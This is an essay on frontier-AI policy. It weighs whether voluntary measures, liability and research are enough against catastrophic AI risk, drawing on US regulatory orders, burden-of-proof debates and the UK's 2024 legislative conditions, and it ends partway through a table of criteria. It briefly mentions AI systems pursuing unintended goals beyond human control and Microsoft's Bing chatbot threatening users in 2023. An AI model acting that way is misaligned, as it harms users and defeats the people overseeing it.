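# Judging whether non-regulatory responses to frontier AI risk are sufficient

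## The principle that regulation should come last

Under the principle that regulation should come last, government should impose binding rules on an activity only when markets, existing law, research and voluntary measures cannot control its risks well enough. American presidents have given federal agencies some version of this instruction since 1981, and the White House budget office applied it to artificial intelligence in November 2020. The principle is directly relevant to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because the companies that build these models have so far provided most of the protection against their gravest risks.

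Frontier AI poses several kinds of risk. A model that finds and exploits software flaws could help attackers break into computer systems faster than defenders can repair them. A model with expert knowledge of biology or chemistry could help someone make a weapon they could not have made alone. Developers could also lose control of an AI system, which would then pursue goals they did not intend and could not correct.

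### Regulation and its alternatives

Regulation means binding rules that government sets in advance and backs with penalties. A non-regulatory response is any way of reducing a risk without new binding rules. Examples include market pressure, liability under existing law, insurance, research, published reports and voluntary commitments. Both kinds of response can be roughly ranked by how much they constrain developers.

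| Instrument | What it involves | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| No new action | Customers, insurers and courts respond under the law as it stands | Non-regulatory |
| Research and advice | Government funds safety research or publishes guidance | Non-regulatory |
| Voluntary standards | Industry bodies write standards and companies choose whether to follow them | Non-regulatory |
| Brokered pledges | Companies make public promises at a government's request | Non-regulatory |
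| Mandatory disclosure | Law obliges developers to report tests, risks or incidents | Regulation |
| Fees and tradable permits | Law puts a price on a harmful activity | Regulation |
| Mandatory safety standards | Law sets a level of safety, often with outside audits | Regulation |
| Licensing | A developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model | Regulation |

Some responses are hard to classify as regulatory or non-regulatory. Tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, counts as non-regulatory because it already exists and courts apply it after the harm, even though it is binding and can cost a company a great deal. A new statute that made AI developers liable for all harm regardless of fault would be regulation. Government-funded research is non-regulatory however much public money goes into it, since it places no duty on any developer. A pledge that a government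 negotiates, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, is also non-regulatory as long as no law compels companies to sign it or keep it, even if they signed mainly for fear of legislation.

Officials have not always used binding rules as the dividing line between regulation and its alternatives. President Clinton's 1993 order on rulemaking lists user fees and marketable permits among the "alternatives to direct regulation", although both depend on binding rules. The distinction matters when someone cites an alternative that works, because a company's risk report is evidence about non-regulatory responses if the company chose to publish it, but evidence about regulation if a statute required it.

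### Market failure

Economists usually justify government intervention by pointing to market failure, which occurs when private incentives lead to a worse result for society than is achievable. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) names externalities and asymmetric information as traditional forms of market failure. Public goods are another.

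An externality is a harm to people outside a transaction. If criminals use a model to write software that shuts down a hospital, the patients suffer harm that neither the developer nor its customers had to consider when they agreed their terms. Information asymmetry arises when one side of a deal knows something important that the other side cannot check. A developer may know from its own tests how easily users can get around a model's safeguards. A business buying access cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, so it has little reason to pay more for care. A public good is something that anyone can use without paying and without using it up. A published method for detecting hidden aims in a model would help every developer, including those that spent nothing on it, so each has some reason to leave the work to the others.

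Fred Smith, president of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, denied in *CEI Comments on OMB's Draft Report to Congress* (2003) that a market failure justifies a rule. He complained that federal officials treated market failure as "a necessary and sufficient condition for regulation", which had led to a search for imperfections measured against a perfect market that exists nowhere. His objection is a good one against anyone who moves straight from a market failure to a rule, because government can fail too. An intervention can make things worse or cost more than it achieves, for instance by writing into law a safety test that the technology outgrows within a year. A market failure gives government a reason to look for a remedy, but the federal documents rightly treat the choice of remedy as a separate question.

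### Executive Order 12866

The American tradition begins with Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981. The order directed agencies to regulate only if the economic benefits outweighed the costs, as *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) recounts. Some early supporters saw the order as a weapon against the regulatory state, and others saw it as good management.

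Clinton replaced it with Executive Order 12866, *Regulatory Planning and Review* (1993). Under this order, an agency should issue a rule only if a statute requires it, if the agency needs it to interpret a statute, or if there is a "compelling public need", such as "material failures of private markets" to protect health, safety, the environment or people's well-being. The agency must identify the problem, ask whether existing law helped to create it, and assess alternatives to direct regulation. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of each option, "including the alternative of not regulating". Unless a statute demands something else, it should choose the approach with the greatest net benefits.

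That last step can favor regulation as easily as oppose it. If a voluntary standard would prevent some harm and a rule would prevent far more at modest extra cost, the agency should choose the rule, and the order does not require it to try the voluntary standard first. The order also applies only to agencies. Congress and the state legislatures can pass AI laws without meeting its conditions, so for them the principle is an argument without legal force.

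Barack Obama repeated the duty to assess alternatives in Executive Order 13563 (Federal Register, 2011), and Clinton's order remains in effect. In July 2026, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews significant rules for the president, was still using that order's threshold of a $100 million annual effect on the economy in its list of draft rules awaiting White House review, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026). In November 2026, two policy analysts were arguing that tax and transfer rules should be exempt from the cost-benefit analysis OIRA requires, as Speck (2026) reported in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*.

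Practice around the order has changed a good deal, however. In January 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14192, under which an agency must repeal ten existing rules for each new one and save more from the repeals than the new rule costs. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi object that this in effect replaces the comparison of benefits and costs with a comparison of costs and savings. An agency that wanted to regulate AI could prove a market failure, show that every voluntary measure falls short and that a rule would do more good than harm, and still have to find ten unrelated rules to repeal. That requirement has no bearing on whether non-regulatory responses are sufficient.

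Trump also extended OIRA's review of individual rules to independent regulatory agencies, which Clinton had exempted. Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025) did this by changing the definition of "agency." The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, must now submit its rules and guidance to OIRA (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). According to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Aims to Eliminate a Record Number of Regulations* (2026), the administration's July 2026 plan marked 702 existing rules for elimination and included the independent agencies' plans for the first time.

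### Circular A-4

Circular A-4 is the manual for the analysis that Clinton's order requires. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House body to which OIRA belongs, issued it in 2003. The circular tells agencies to discuss the market failure that justifies a proposed rule. An order by Joe Biden led OMB to issue a substantially revised version in November 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records. In Executive Order 14192, the White House (2025) told OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 text, so the 2003 version is the one in use.

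It is unclear how much the reversal matters for frontier AI. Both versions required a market failure, though the 2023 draft added people's decision-making biases as a possible ground for rules. Cordes, an economist who reviewed that draft for OMB, was wary of the addition because regulators may have their own biases.

The discount rate, which sets how much less a future harm counts than a present one, changed more. According to Cordes, the 2003 default was 7 percent a year and the 2023 draft proposed 1.7 percent. The present value of a harm is its size divided by (1 + r)^t, where r is the rate and t is the number of years until it happens. A $1 billion harm thirty years away is worth about $131 million today at 7 percent and about $603 million at 1.7 percent. For the same harm three years away, the figures are about $816 million and $951 million. The lower rate would have strengthened the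 case for rules against slow or lasting damage much more than the case for rules against an attack in the next few years.

Where the harm occurs probably matters more. Under the 2003 text, agencies should focus on costs and benefits to people in the United States and report effects elsewhere separately. A pandemic or a large cyberattack would do much of its damage abroad, and the main total would exclude that damage.

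Clinton's order also requires agencies to consider benefits that are hard to quantify. Yet Fraas and his co-authors report that in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency declined to put a money value on the health benefits of a rule on gas turbines because it considered the estimates too uncertain. If an agency treated frontier AI the same way, its analysis of a rule to prevent a rare catastrophe would include precise costs but no measured benefit.

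### The AI memorandum of 2020

The Office of Management and Budget applied the principle to AI in memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020). Trump's executive order of February 2019 had called for the memorandum within 180 days, but it took nearly 21 months, according to FedScoop (2020).

OMB wrote that "forbearing from new regulation may be appropriate in some cases" and that agencies should consider new regulation "only after they have decided", in light of the preceding section of its guidance and other considerations, that federal regulation "is necessary". Taken literally, this is circular, since an agency can hardly decide that a rule is necessary without considering one. The workable reading is that agencies should decide that a rule is necessary before drafting it.

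If an agency concludes that existing rules suffice, or that a new rule would not be worth its costs, it may do nothing or turn to non-regulatory approaches. OMB gives four examples:

- policy guidance or frameworks for a particular sector, including playbooks written with industry
- pilot programs and experiments, in which an agency grants waivers or safe harbors from existing rules and may collect data on the results
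- voluntary consensus standards, which private bodies develop and which agencies must prefer to standards of their own
- voluntary frameworks, such as guidelines, credentials, datasets and tools for managing risk

OMB offers all four as ways to address risk, but a pilot program of this kind works by relaxing rules, and the stated purpose of the sector guidance is to encourage innovation. The list omits liability, insurance and companies' own risk reports. OMB also did not say what would show that a voluntary framework had failed. It only asked agencies to revisit their risk assessments "at appropriate intervals."

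The memorandum applies less directly to frontier AI than its title suggests, because OMB focused it on "narrow" AI, which performs specialized tasks, whereas frontier models are general-purpose. In the technical appendix, however, OMB (2020) recognized a risk that AI's pursuit of its defined goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent", which is close to what people now call loss of control. OMB also recommended a tiered approach there, with light measures or none for low risks and closer attention to failures, backup systems and means of control for high ones.

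OMB does not appear to have withdrawn M-21-06. Its April 2025 AI memorandum covers agencies' own use of AI, not the regulation of private companies. The 2020 guidance may have had little effect, however. Agencies had to submit plans by May 2021, and the Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021) states only that the department had no information to report. That is a thin response from an agency with large AI programs, though it proves little about other agencies.

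### The Brookings criticism

The best-known objections came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Its *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* praised the memorandum's sector-by-sector approach, attention to degrees of risk and support for technical standards. But it objected that OMB had written at length about innovation and barriers to AI, and much less about discrimination, corporate surveillance or the difficulty of getting redress for an algorithm's decision. It also argued that OMB had framed its ten principles for AI, among them public trust, fairness and safety, as a checklist that agencies must complete before making any new rule. Brookings thought this suggested an intent to head off regulation in areas such as medical devices and self-driving cars, where it believed new rules were already clearly needed. It also worried that OIRA's small staff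 might lack the expertise to review AI rules well.

The charge about the checklist is only partly right. Brookings quotes OMB's sentence on necessity without the words "after they have decided", which leave the decision with the agency. The sentence also refers to a different section, "Encouraging Innovation and Growth in AI", which comes before the ten principles. This helps Brookings on its main point, because the one passage that OMB singled out for agencies to consult before finding a rule necessary is about not hampering innovation.

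The memorandum can still reasonably be defended. OMB accepted that narrow, evidence-based rules against specific risks could help American companies, and that reducing accidents through regulation can build public trust. It told agencies to compare an AI system with whatever the system would replace, which guards against banning a tool that is imperfect but safer than the alternative. Its warning that detailed technical rules would become outdated looks sound after six years of rapid change. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) called the approach light-touch but noted that it directed agencies to draw up formal plans, and *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*, an analysis by another firm, found signs in the memorandum that more regulation might follow. The memorandum discourages hasty rules without forbidding regulation. Its weakness is that it gives agencies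 no way to tell when voluntary measures are no longer enough.

### Three strengths of the principle

The principle that regulation should come last has weaker and stricter versions. The weakest requires officials to examine the alternatives before they regulate, but lets them choose whichever option is best. A stricter version lets officials regulate only if they judge that the alternatives will be inadequate. The strictest lets them regulate only after the alternatives have been tried and shown to be inadequate.

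A hypothetical case shows how much these differ. Tests show that the newest models can guide a person with little training through a difficult step in making a pathogen. Five developers have promised to build in safeguards against this and have done so. A sixth, with an equally capable model, has made no such promise. Nobody has yet misused any of the models, and officials are considering a rule that would require safeguards from all six.

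Under a duty to consider, the officials compare the promises with the rule and can adopt the rule at once if its net benefits are greater. They could do so even if the sixth developer had signed. If they need a finding of inadequacy, they can point to the sixth developer, because anyone who wants help with a pathogen will go to the model without safeguards. They can still act before anyone is hurt, but they would lose that argument if the sixth developer signed up and its safeguards tested well. If they need a record of failure, they have to wait, because no company has broken a promise and no attack has taken place.

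Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to consider alternatives to regulation, apply a net benefits test and show a compelling public need. M-21-06 comes closer to requiring a finding that the alternatives are inadequate, because of its language about necessity. The UK government's 2024 conditions for legislating on AI also depend on a judgment of whether existing measures are adequate. Neither American document requires a record of failure, so the claim that long-standing policy forbids rules until voluntary measures have visibly failed overstates what the policy requires.

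The strictest version of the principle may still be right for some risks. When harms are small and reversible, waiting for a record of failures does little damage and teaches officials what a rule should contain. Whether it is right for a pathogen depends on what counts as failure. The record can build up before anyone is harmed if a broken promise or a failed safeguard test is enough. If only an actual attack counts, officials would have to wait for the event they were trying to prevent.

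## Who should have to prove what, and how strong the evidence must be

Officials who ask whether voluntary measures control a risk will often find the evidence inconclusive. In the pathogen case, they might have an alarming test result, several company promises and no attack to point to. Their decision then depends on the burden of proof, which determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof, which is how strong that side's evidence must be. Courts fix both in advance, but there is no agreed burden or standard in AI policy.

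Almost everyone calls for "evidence-based" policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to federal agencies, points out that two American administrations with sharply different views on regulation both issued directives in favor of it. People disagree mainly about what should happen while the evidence is still thin. Some would leave developers alone until someone proves serious harm, others would restrict developers until they prove safety, and a third group would start with rules that make developers produce evidence.

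### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, calls his position "permissionless innovation". *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) applies it to AI. The paper argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them must make "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society. Without such a case, problems, "if they develop at all, can be addressed later". The paper cites the commercial internet of the 1990s, which it says flourished under light regulation. It also argues that forecasting is difficult, since many predicted crises never arrive, and that a developer who needs constant permission from several regulators may never build something useful.

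This, like waiting for a record of failure, is a sensible default only for harms that people can undo. Thierer and his co-authors also forecast that most AI of the next few decades would remain specialized and useless outside its intended purpose. General-purpose models appeared within a few years. That mistake supports their point about forecasting, but it also removes one of their reasons for patience.

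Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept that governments have often regulated new technologies badly, and think that excessive rules on nuclear power may have led to many deaths from air pollution. But they note that nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. They think people who would leave AI to the market usually doubt, at least tacitly, that the technology will ever become that powerful.

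A different argument for putting the burden on regulators comes from Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*. It borrows from the economist Harold Demsetz, who in 1969 gave the name "Nirvana approach" to the habit Fred Smith complained of, measuring real markets against an ideal that exists nowhere. Zhang finds three fallacies of this kind in proposals for AI:

- "The grass is always greener" is the belief that government would do better because companies do badly. Regulators may have less expertise than companies, poorer information and slower reactions.
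- "Free lunch" thinking ignores what a rule costs. Zhang's example is a provision in China's 2023 measures on generative AI that in effect demands zero risk, which leads chatbots to refuse ordinary requests.
- "People could be different" is the habit of comparing a world that contains AI with a world that contains no risk, when people already live with bias, error and opaque decisions.

Zhang is right that evidence of a company breaking its promises shows that the promises were inadequate but leaves open whether a rule would work better. Anyone proposing a rule must therefore also show that a feasible rule would do better than the non-regulatory response at an acceptable cost. The record of existing AI laws is the natural place to look for that evidence.

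Conversely, evidence that regulators are slow and ill-informed does not show that companies are controlling the risk. Zhang thinks self-regulation can work, especially when users can see the improvement and want it. But users can see whether a chatbot gives better answers more easily than whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen, which they cannot see at all. Zhang also says that the essay does not challenge any specific proposal, so it cannot be used as evidence against any particular AI law.

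### The precautionary principle

Supporters of the precautionary principle hold that government may act against a serious threat before scientists are certain about it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, applies this principle to AI. It argues that advanced AI might cause human extinction, and that although experts disagree on whether it will, proof could come too late because people may get only one chance to keep control of a system more intelligent than they are. It also argues that companies and countries cannot be relied on to restrain themselves, because they are in a race that none of them can safely quit on its own. The article concludes that international law, including the human right to life, requires states to regulate.

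That duty falls on states and leaves open what a developer must prove. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments decide which levels of risk are intolerable and that developers be required to show their models stay below them. Developers would do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. By the paper's own account, safety cases are hard to write for a general-purpose model, whose capabilities may interact in ways nobody has tested.

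Opponents often attack the most extreme version of the precautionary principle, which would prohibit anything that might be dangerous until its maker proved it safe. Winter and Bullock reject this version because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. They object less to the European Union's version, which weighs the cost of regulating against the cost of failing to regulate. Wallsten, Oh Lam and Lovin (2025) of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, are more critical in *Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy*. They accept that precaution may suit an extremely risk-averse population but warn that it can stifle useful innovation. They want government to measure first and, as OMB's 2020 memorandum did, compare an AI system with what it would replace.

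A narrower version applies only to catastrophe. Its supporters argue that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, such as the end of all life, outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies may not reduce the danger if authoritarian states continue the research. They add that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so restricting it could also risk an infinite loss.

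The second reply is strong against anyone who relies only on the claim that the possible loss is infinite. It has less force against a rule that requires a particular safeguard, because a model that refuses to help with pathogens can still help design vaccines. The harder problem for supporters of the precautionary principle is to say how plausible a threat must be before the principle applies. Without some minimum, it would cover every imaginable disaster.

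### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers write and follow safety plans. He said policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), published that same month by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, said the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

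The newsletter Transformer replied that, for catastrophes, people hope never to have the evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, went further and argued that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Thin evidence may justify postponing the ban, but it cannot justify postponing the labels, because people use them to find out what they are eating.

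They list 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence. The rules could require developers to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, and report serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the goals, and the United States had met only one, by setting up a government AI institute. Winter and Bullock record that California and New York have since passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk.

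Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies not to write down hazards because injured customers could use the documents in court. Technology companies also employ or fund many AI researchers. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed action for years by demanding more proof, and Casper and colleagues fear the same will happen with AI. They also object that five of the 2024 statement's seventeen authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. This is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not show that the statement's argument is wrong.

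Casper and his co-authors answer two objections. The first is that their rules would burden developers. They reply that process rules cost much less than bans, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most expensive things on the list. The second objection is that reporting leads to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers.

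The second answer is convincing, but the first supports both sides of the argument. If the leading companies already do what a rule requires, the rule burdens them little and changes little. It is then useful because it binds companies that have promised nothing and makes the others keep their promises. The distinction between process and substance can also become unclear. For example, one of the 15 goals would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could turn common practice into a legal standard.

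Newsom responded to the dispute by asking three academics to organize a report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was published in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. It counts simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, along with observed harm. It notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The comparison makes AI forecasting look somewhat more reliable than it is, because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions and nobody has one that predicts what the next AI model will be able to do.

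Tests of existing models provide firmer evidence. The California report cites OpenAI's statement of April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, and Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Wallsten and his co-authors wrote in March 2025 that "very little evidence exists about what and even whether to regulate". That claim was already debatable for biological risk, but the newer evidence comes from companies testing their own products.

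The two camps agree on more than their exchanges suggest. Bommasani was the lead author of the 2024 statement that Casper and his colleagues criticized, yet the California report he helped write supports disclosure requirements, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. In July 2025, he and 19 other scholars called in *Science* for policy that helps generate evidence (Stanford HAI, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, 2025). The remaining disagreement is mostly about when the evidence would be strong enough for substantive rules.

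### The break-even formula

A simple calculation shows how likely a disaster must be before a rule is worth its cost. Let C be the rule's yearly cost to society, including any useful innovation it prevents. Let L be the loss from the disaster, p the probability that it happens in a given year, and r the share of that risk the rule removes. Each year the rule prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. It is worth its cost when that amount exceeds C, which means when

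p > C / (r × L)

The figures below are purely illustrative.

| Case | C | r | L | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 billion | 30% | $1 trillion | 0.33% |
| Less effective rule | $1 billion | 10% | $1 trillion | 1% |
| More expensive rule | $10 billion | 30% | $1 trillion | 3.3% |
| Larger disaster | $1 billion | 30% | $10 trillion | 0.033% |
| Only the quarter of the loss that falls in the United States counts | $1 billion | 30% | $250 billion | 1.3% |

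In the starting case, the rule is worth adopting if the annual chance of the disaster is more than about 1 in 300. Officials only have to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold, so they do not need an exact probability.

Whether a rule is worth adopting depends on the probability of disaster that remains after non-regulatory responses take effect. Suppose that without any safeguards the disaster would have a 1 percent chance each year. If voluntary measures remove half of that risk, 0.5 percent remains and the rule in the first row is worth adopting, but if they remove four-fifths, only 0.2 percent remains and the rule is not worth adopting.

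People who put the burden of proof on regulators dispute nearly every input. Wallsten and his co-authors say there is no reliable estimate of either the probability or the cost of an AI acting beyond human control. Thierer's concern about lost innovation implies a high C. Zhang's doubts about government competence imply a low r, and the table shows that cutting r from 30 to 10 percent triples the probability needed.

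Those who favor precaution emphasize L. If L is infinite, the break-even probability is zero, and any rule that removes some of the risk passes, however expensive it is. Officials then cannot use the formula to distinguish good rules from bad ones. A very large but finite L is more useful because officials must still compare costs.

Casper and his co-authors mostly dispute the size of C, which they think is small for process rules. A reporting requirement may also have a small r, because a report does not by itself stop an attack. Much of the requirement's benefit is better knowledge of p, r and L. The formula omits this benefit, so it understates the value of rules that produce evidence.

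Estimates of p are weak, and more data may not fix the problem. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts have not thought of many of the ways frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, so they have no complete list of events to assign probabilities to. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios while a separate group, working like insurance underwriters, estimates how likely and how costly each would be. This would make the assumptions behind the estimates visible, though the uncertainty would remain.

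The inputs people use vary enormously. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and government caps it. The regime cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent in one scenario (an r of about 47 percent) and from 25 to 10 percent in another (an r of 60 percent). The paper stresses that these figures are illustrations, not estimates. Someone who believed even the lower pair would think a $1 billion rule clearly worth the money, while someone who put the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in a million would think the money wasted.

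### Irreversible harm and rules that are hard to repeal

The formula assumes that officials decide once, with the knowledge they have. They can often wait and learn more, but this helps only if they can still change course afterward. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the example of building on a natural area to show that a positive expected return is not enough to justify a decision that cannot be undone when better information is coming. The return must also be large enough to make up for losing the chance to choose differently later. Economists call the value of that chance option value.

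Publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, is a decision of this kind because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose publishing brings $10 billion in benefits if the model is safe, including $1 billion in the first year, and does $100 billion of damage if it is dangerous. If nobody expects to learn more, publishing is worthwhile if the chance of danger is below about 9 percent. If a year of testing would settle the question, waiting is better whenever that chance exceeds about 1 percent, because waiting costs at most $1 billion and could avoid the $100 billion loss.

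A precaution against irreversible harm therefore requires less evidence. In this example, the threshold falls from 9 percent to 1 percent. The effect would be much smaller if the developer kept the model on its own servers and could withdraw it as soon as problems appeared. It would disappear if the year of testing produced no new information.

Rules can be hard to reverse too. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes tend to last longer than people expect, and that early rules often miss their target. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once.

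The first rule in the table shows how much it matters whether government can repeal a rule early. Suppose the disaster has a 1 percent chance each year if the risk is real and no chance if it is not, and a year of research will show which is true. If government can repeal the rule after that year, it should adopt the rule now when the chance that the risk is real exceeds about 33 percent. If the rule has to stay in force for ten years, that chance must exceed about 83 percent, because government could instead wait a year and adopt the rule only if the research shows the risk is real.

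Supporters of a rule should have to prove less if the rule has an expiry date. A temporary rule against irreversible harm needs the least evidence, and a permanent rule against reversible harm needs the most.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting can also make a technology harder to change. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as he put it in a passage quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). By the time its effects are clear, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive.

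Legislatures and agencies move more slowly than technology, which scholars call the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) concludes that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete information. For instance, they might tighten a safety standard when interim tests reveal a dangerous capability, without waiting for a full study of how likely it is to cause harm.

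People draw different conclusions from the history of the internet. Thierer and his co-authors argue that the industry flourished because government held back, while the California report points to early technical decisions that persisted even as the risks became clear. Both accounts may be true, since a policy can produce rapid growth and still leave problems that are expensive to fix.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. One common answer, according to *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025), is to keep the technology flexible enough to correct later. Winter and Bullock want government to stay flexible too, avoiding strict rules for now but spending heavily on expertise, secure testing and adaptable legal powers, because these take years to build. They argue that a 5 percent chance of helping would justify almost any amount of public money. That argument is too broad, since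 it would support nearly any project described as preparation, but their point about lead times is good.

Another answer is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. Under an if-then commitment, a developer or government names a dangerous capability and the safeguards that must be in place once a model has it. People who disagree about how soon the capability will appear can still agree on what to do when it does. A writer in Transformer favored a law that would make companies write and honor such commitments without dictating their content. The writer warned that if lawmakers waited until a model had the dangerous capability, legislation might take another two years.

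If-then commitments leave open who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. A developer that runs its own tests while racing its competitors has a strong reason to conclude that its model has not. When a result is ambiguous, someone must still bear the burden of proof, and a commitment that does not assign that burden leaves the original dispute unresolved.

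## Criteria for calling non-regulatory responses sufficient

In February 2024, the British government described the conditions under which it would stop relying on voluntary measures for frontier AI. These conditions cover most of what a test of sufficiency needs, but they don't include a way to measure sufficiency.

### The UK conditions of 2024

The conditions appear in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a response to a public consultation. The government expected that every country would eventually need AI legislation. It worried, however, that early rules might miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. It would therefore consider legislating only if:

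- existing mitigations were no longer adequate
- it had identified interventions that would reduce the risks in a targeted way
- it was not sufficiently confident that all relevant parties would implement voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively
- it was confident that mandatory measures would significantly reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition

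This wording splits the burden of proof. To legislate, ministers need only lack confidence that companies will keep their promises, but they must be confident that the proposed rule would work. If the evidence on both is thin, the voluntary system continues.

The government did not define the important terms. It did not say how much risk could remain under adequate mitigations, how much confidence was sufficient, or whether "all relevant parties" included foreign companies and developers that publish their models openly. It also did not say who would make these judgments or by when. Its list of questions for later work included when to intervene and what threshold should trigger intervention.

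The government had largely answered its own question about existing legal powers. It wrote that many regulators can struggle to enforce existing rules on the developers of the most powerful systems, and that general-purpose models do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. It also warned that voluntary governance would become much harder if more firms built highly capable models.

### What Britain has done since

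Leading companies had voluntarily pledged to give priority access to their models to the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body founded in 2023 and now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). But in 2024 a parliamentary committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

Labour won power in July 2024 and used its first King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, to promise to seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) noted that the government had not yet kept this promise. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* complained that there was still no bill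 or consultation 20 months after the promise.

In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary approach before the Business and Trade Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He argued that officials should judge the system by its outcome, and that putting it into law was secondary. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test the closed frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that it had achieved this through AISI's expertise, without a statute. In August he said the government would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*). Like the 2024 conditions, his statement did not specify what would count as a failure to protect the public.

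Pressure for a law grew in the autumn. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. That month ministers declined to support a backbench bill to ban superintelligent AI but were exploring narrower measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI but is 'exploring' targeted* (Figueiredo, 2026). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the renamed Commons committee that had questioned Narayan, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers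 & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham then acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). On November 30 he announced a cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement on human control, transparency, independent checks and beneficial use, as set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. These aims for negotiation do not make the 2024 conditions more specific, and nearly three years later officials still have no agreed way to tell whether Britain has met them.

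### The seven criteria

To apply a test, officials need something to observe and a result that counts as failure. The seven criteria below draw on the UK conditions, the weaknesses that MPs identified and the particular problems of catastrophic risk. Officials should apply them to one risk at a time, since voluntary measures that control fraud well may do little to control pathogens.

| Criterion | Question | Observable measure | Result that counts as failure |
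|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does every developer able to cause the harm take part? | Share of developers with a sufficiently capable model that have adopted the measure | A capable developer stays outside, and its model could cause the harm |
| Adequacy | Would the measures work if developers carried them out? | How often skilled testers defeat the safeguards | Testers succeed more often than the level officials have agreed to tolerate |
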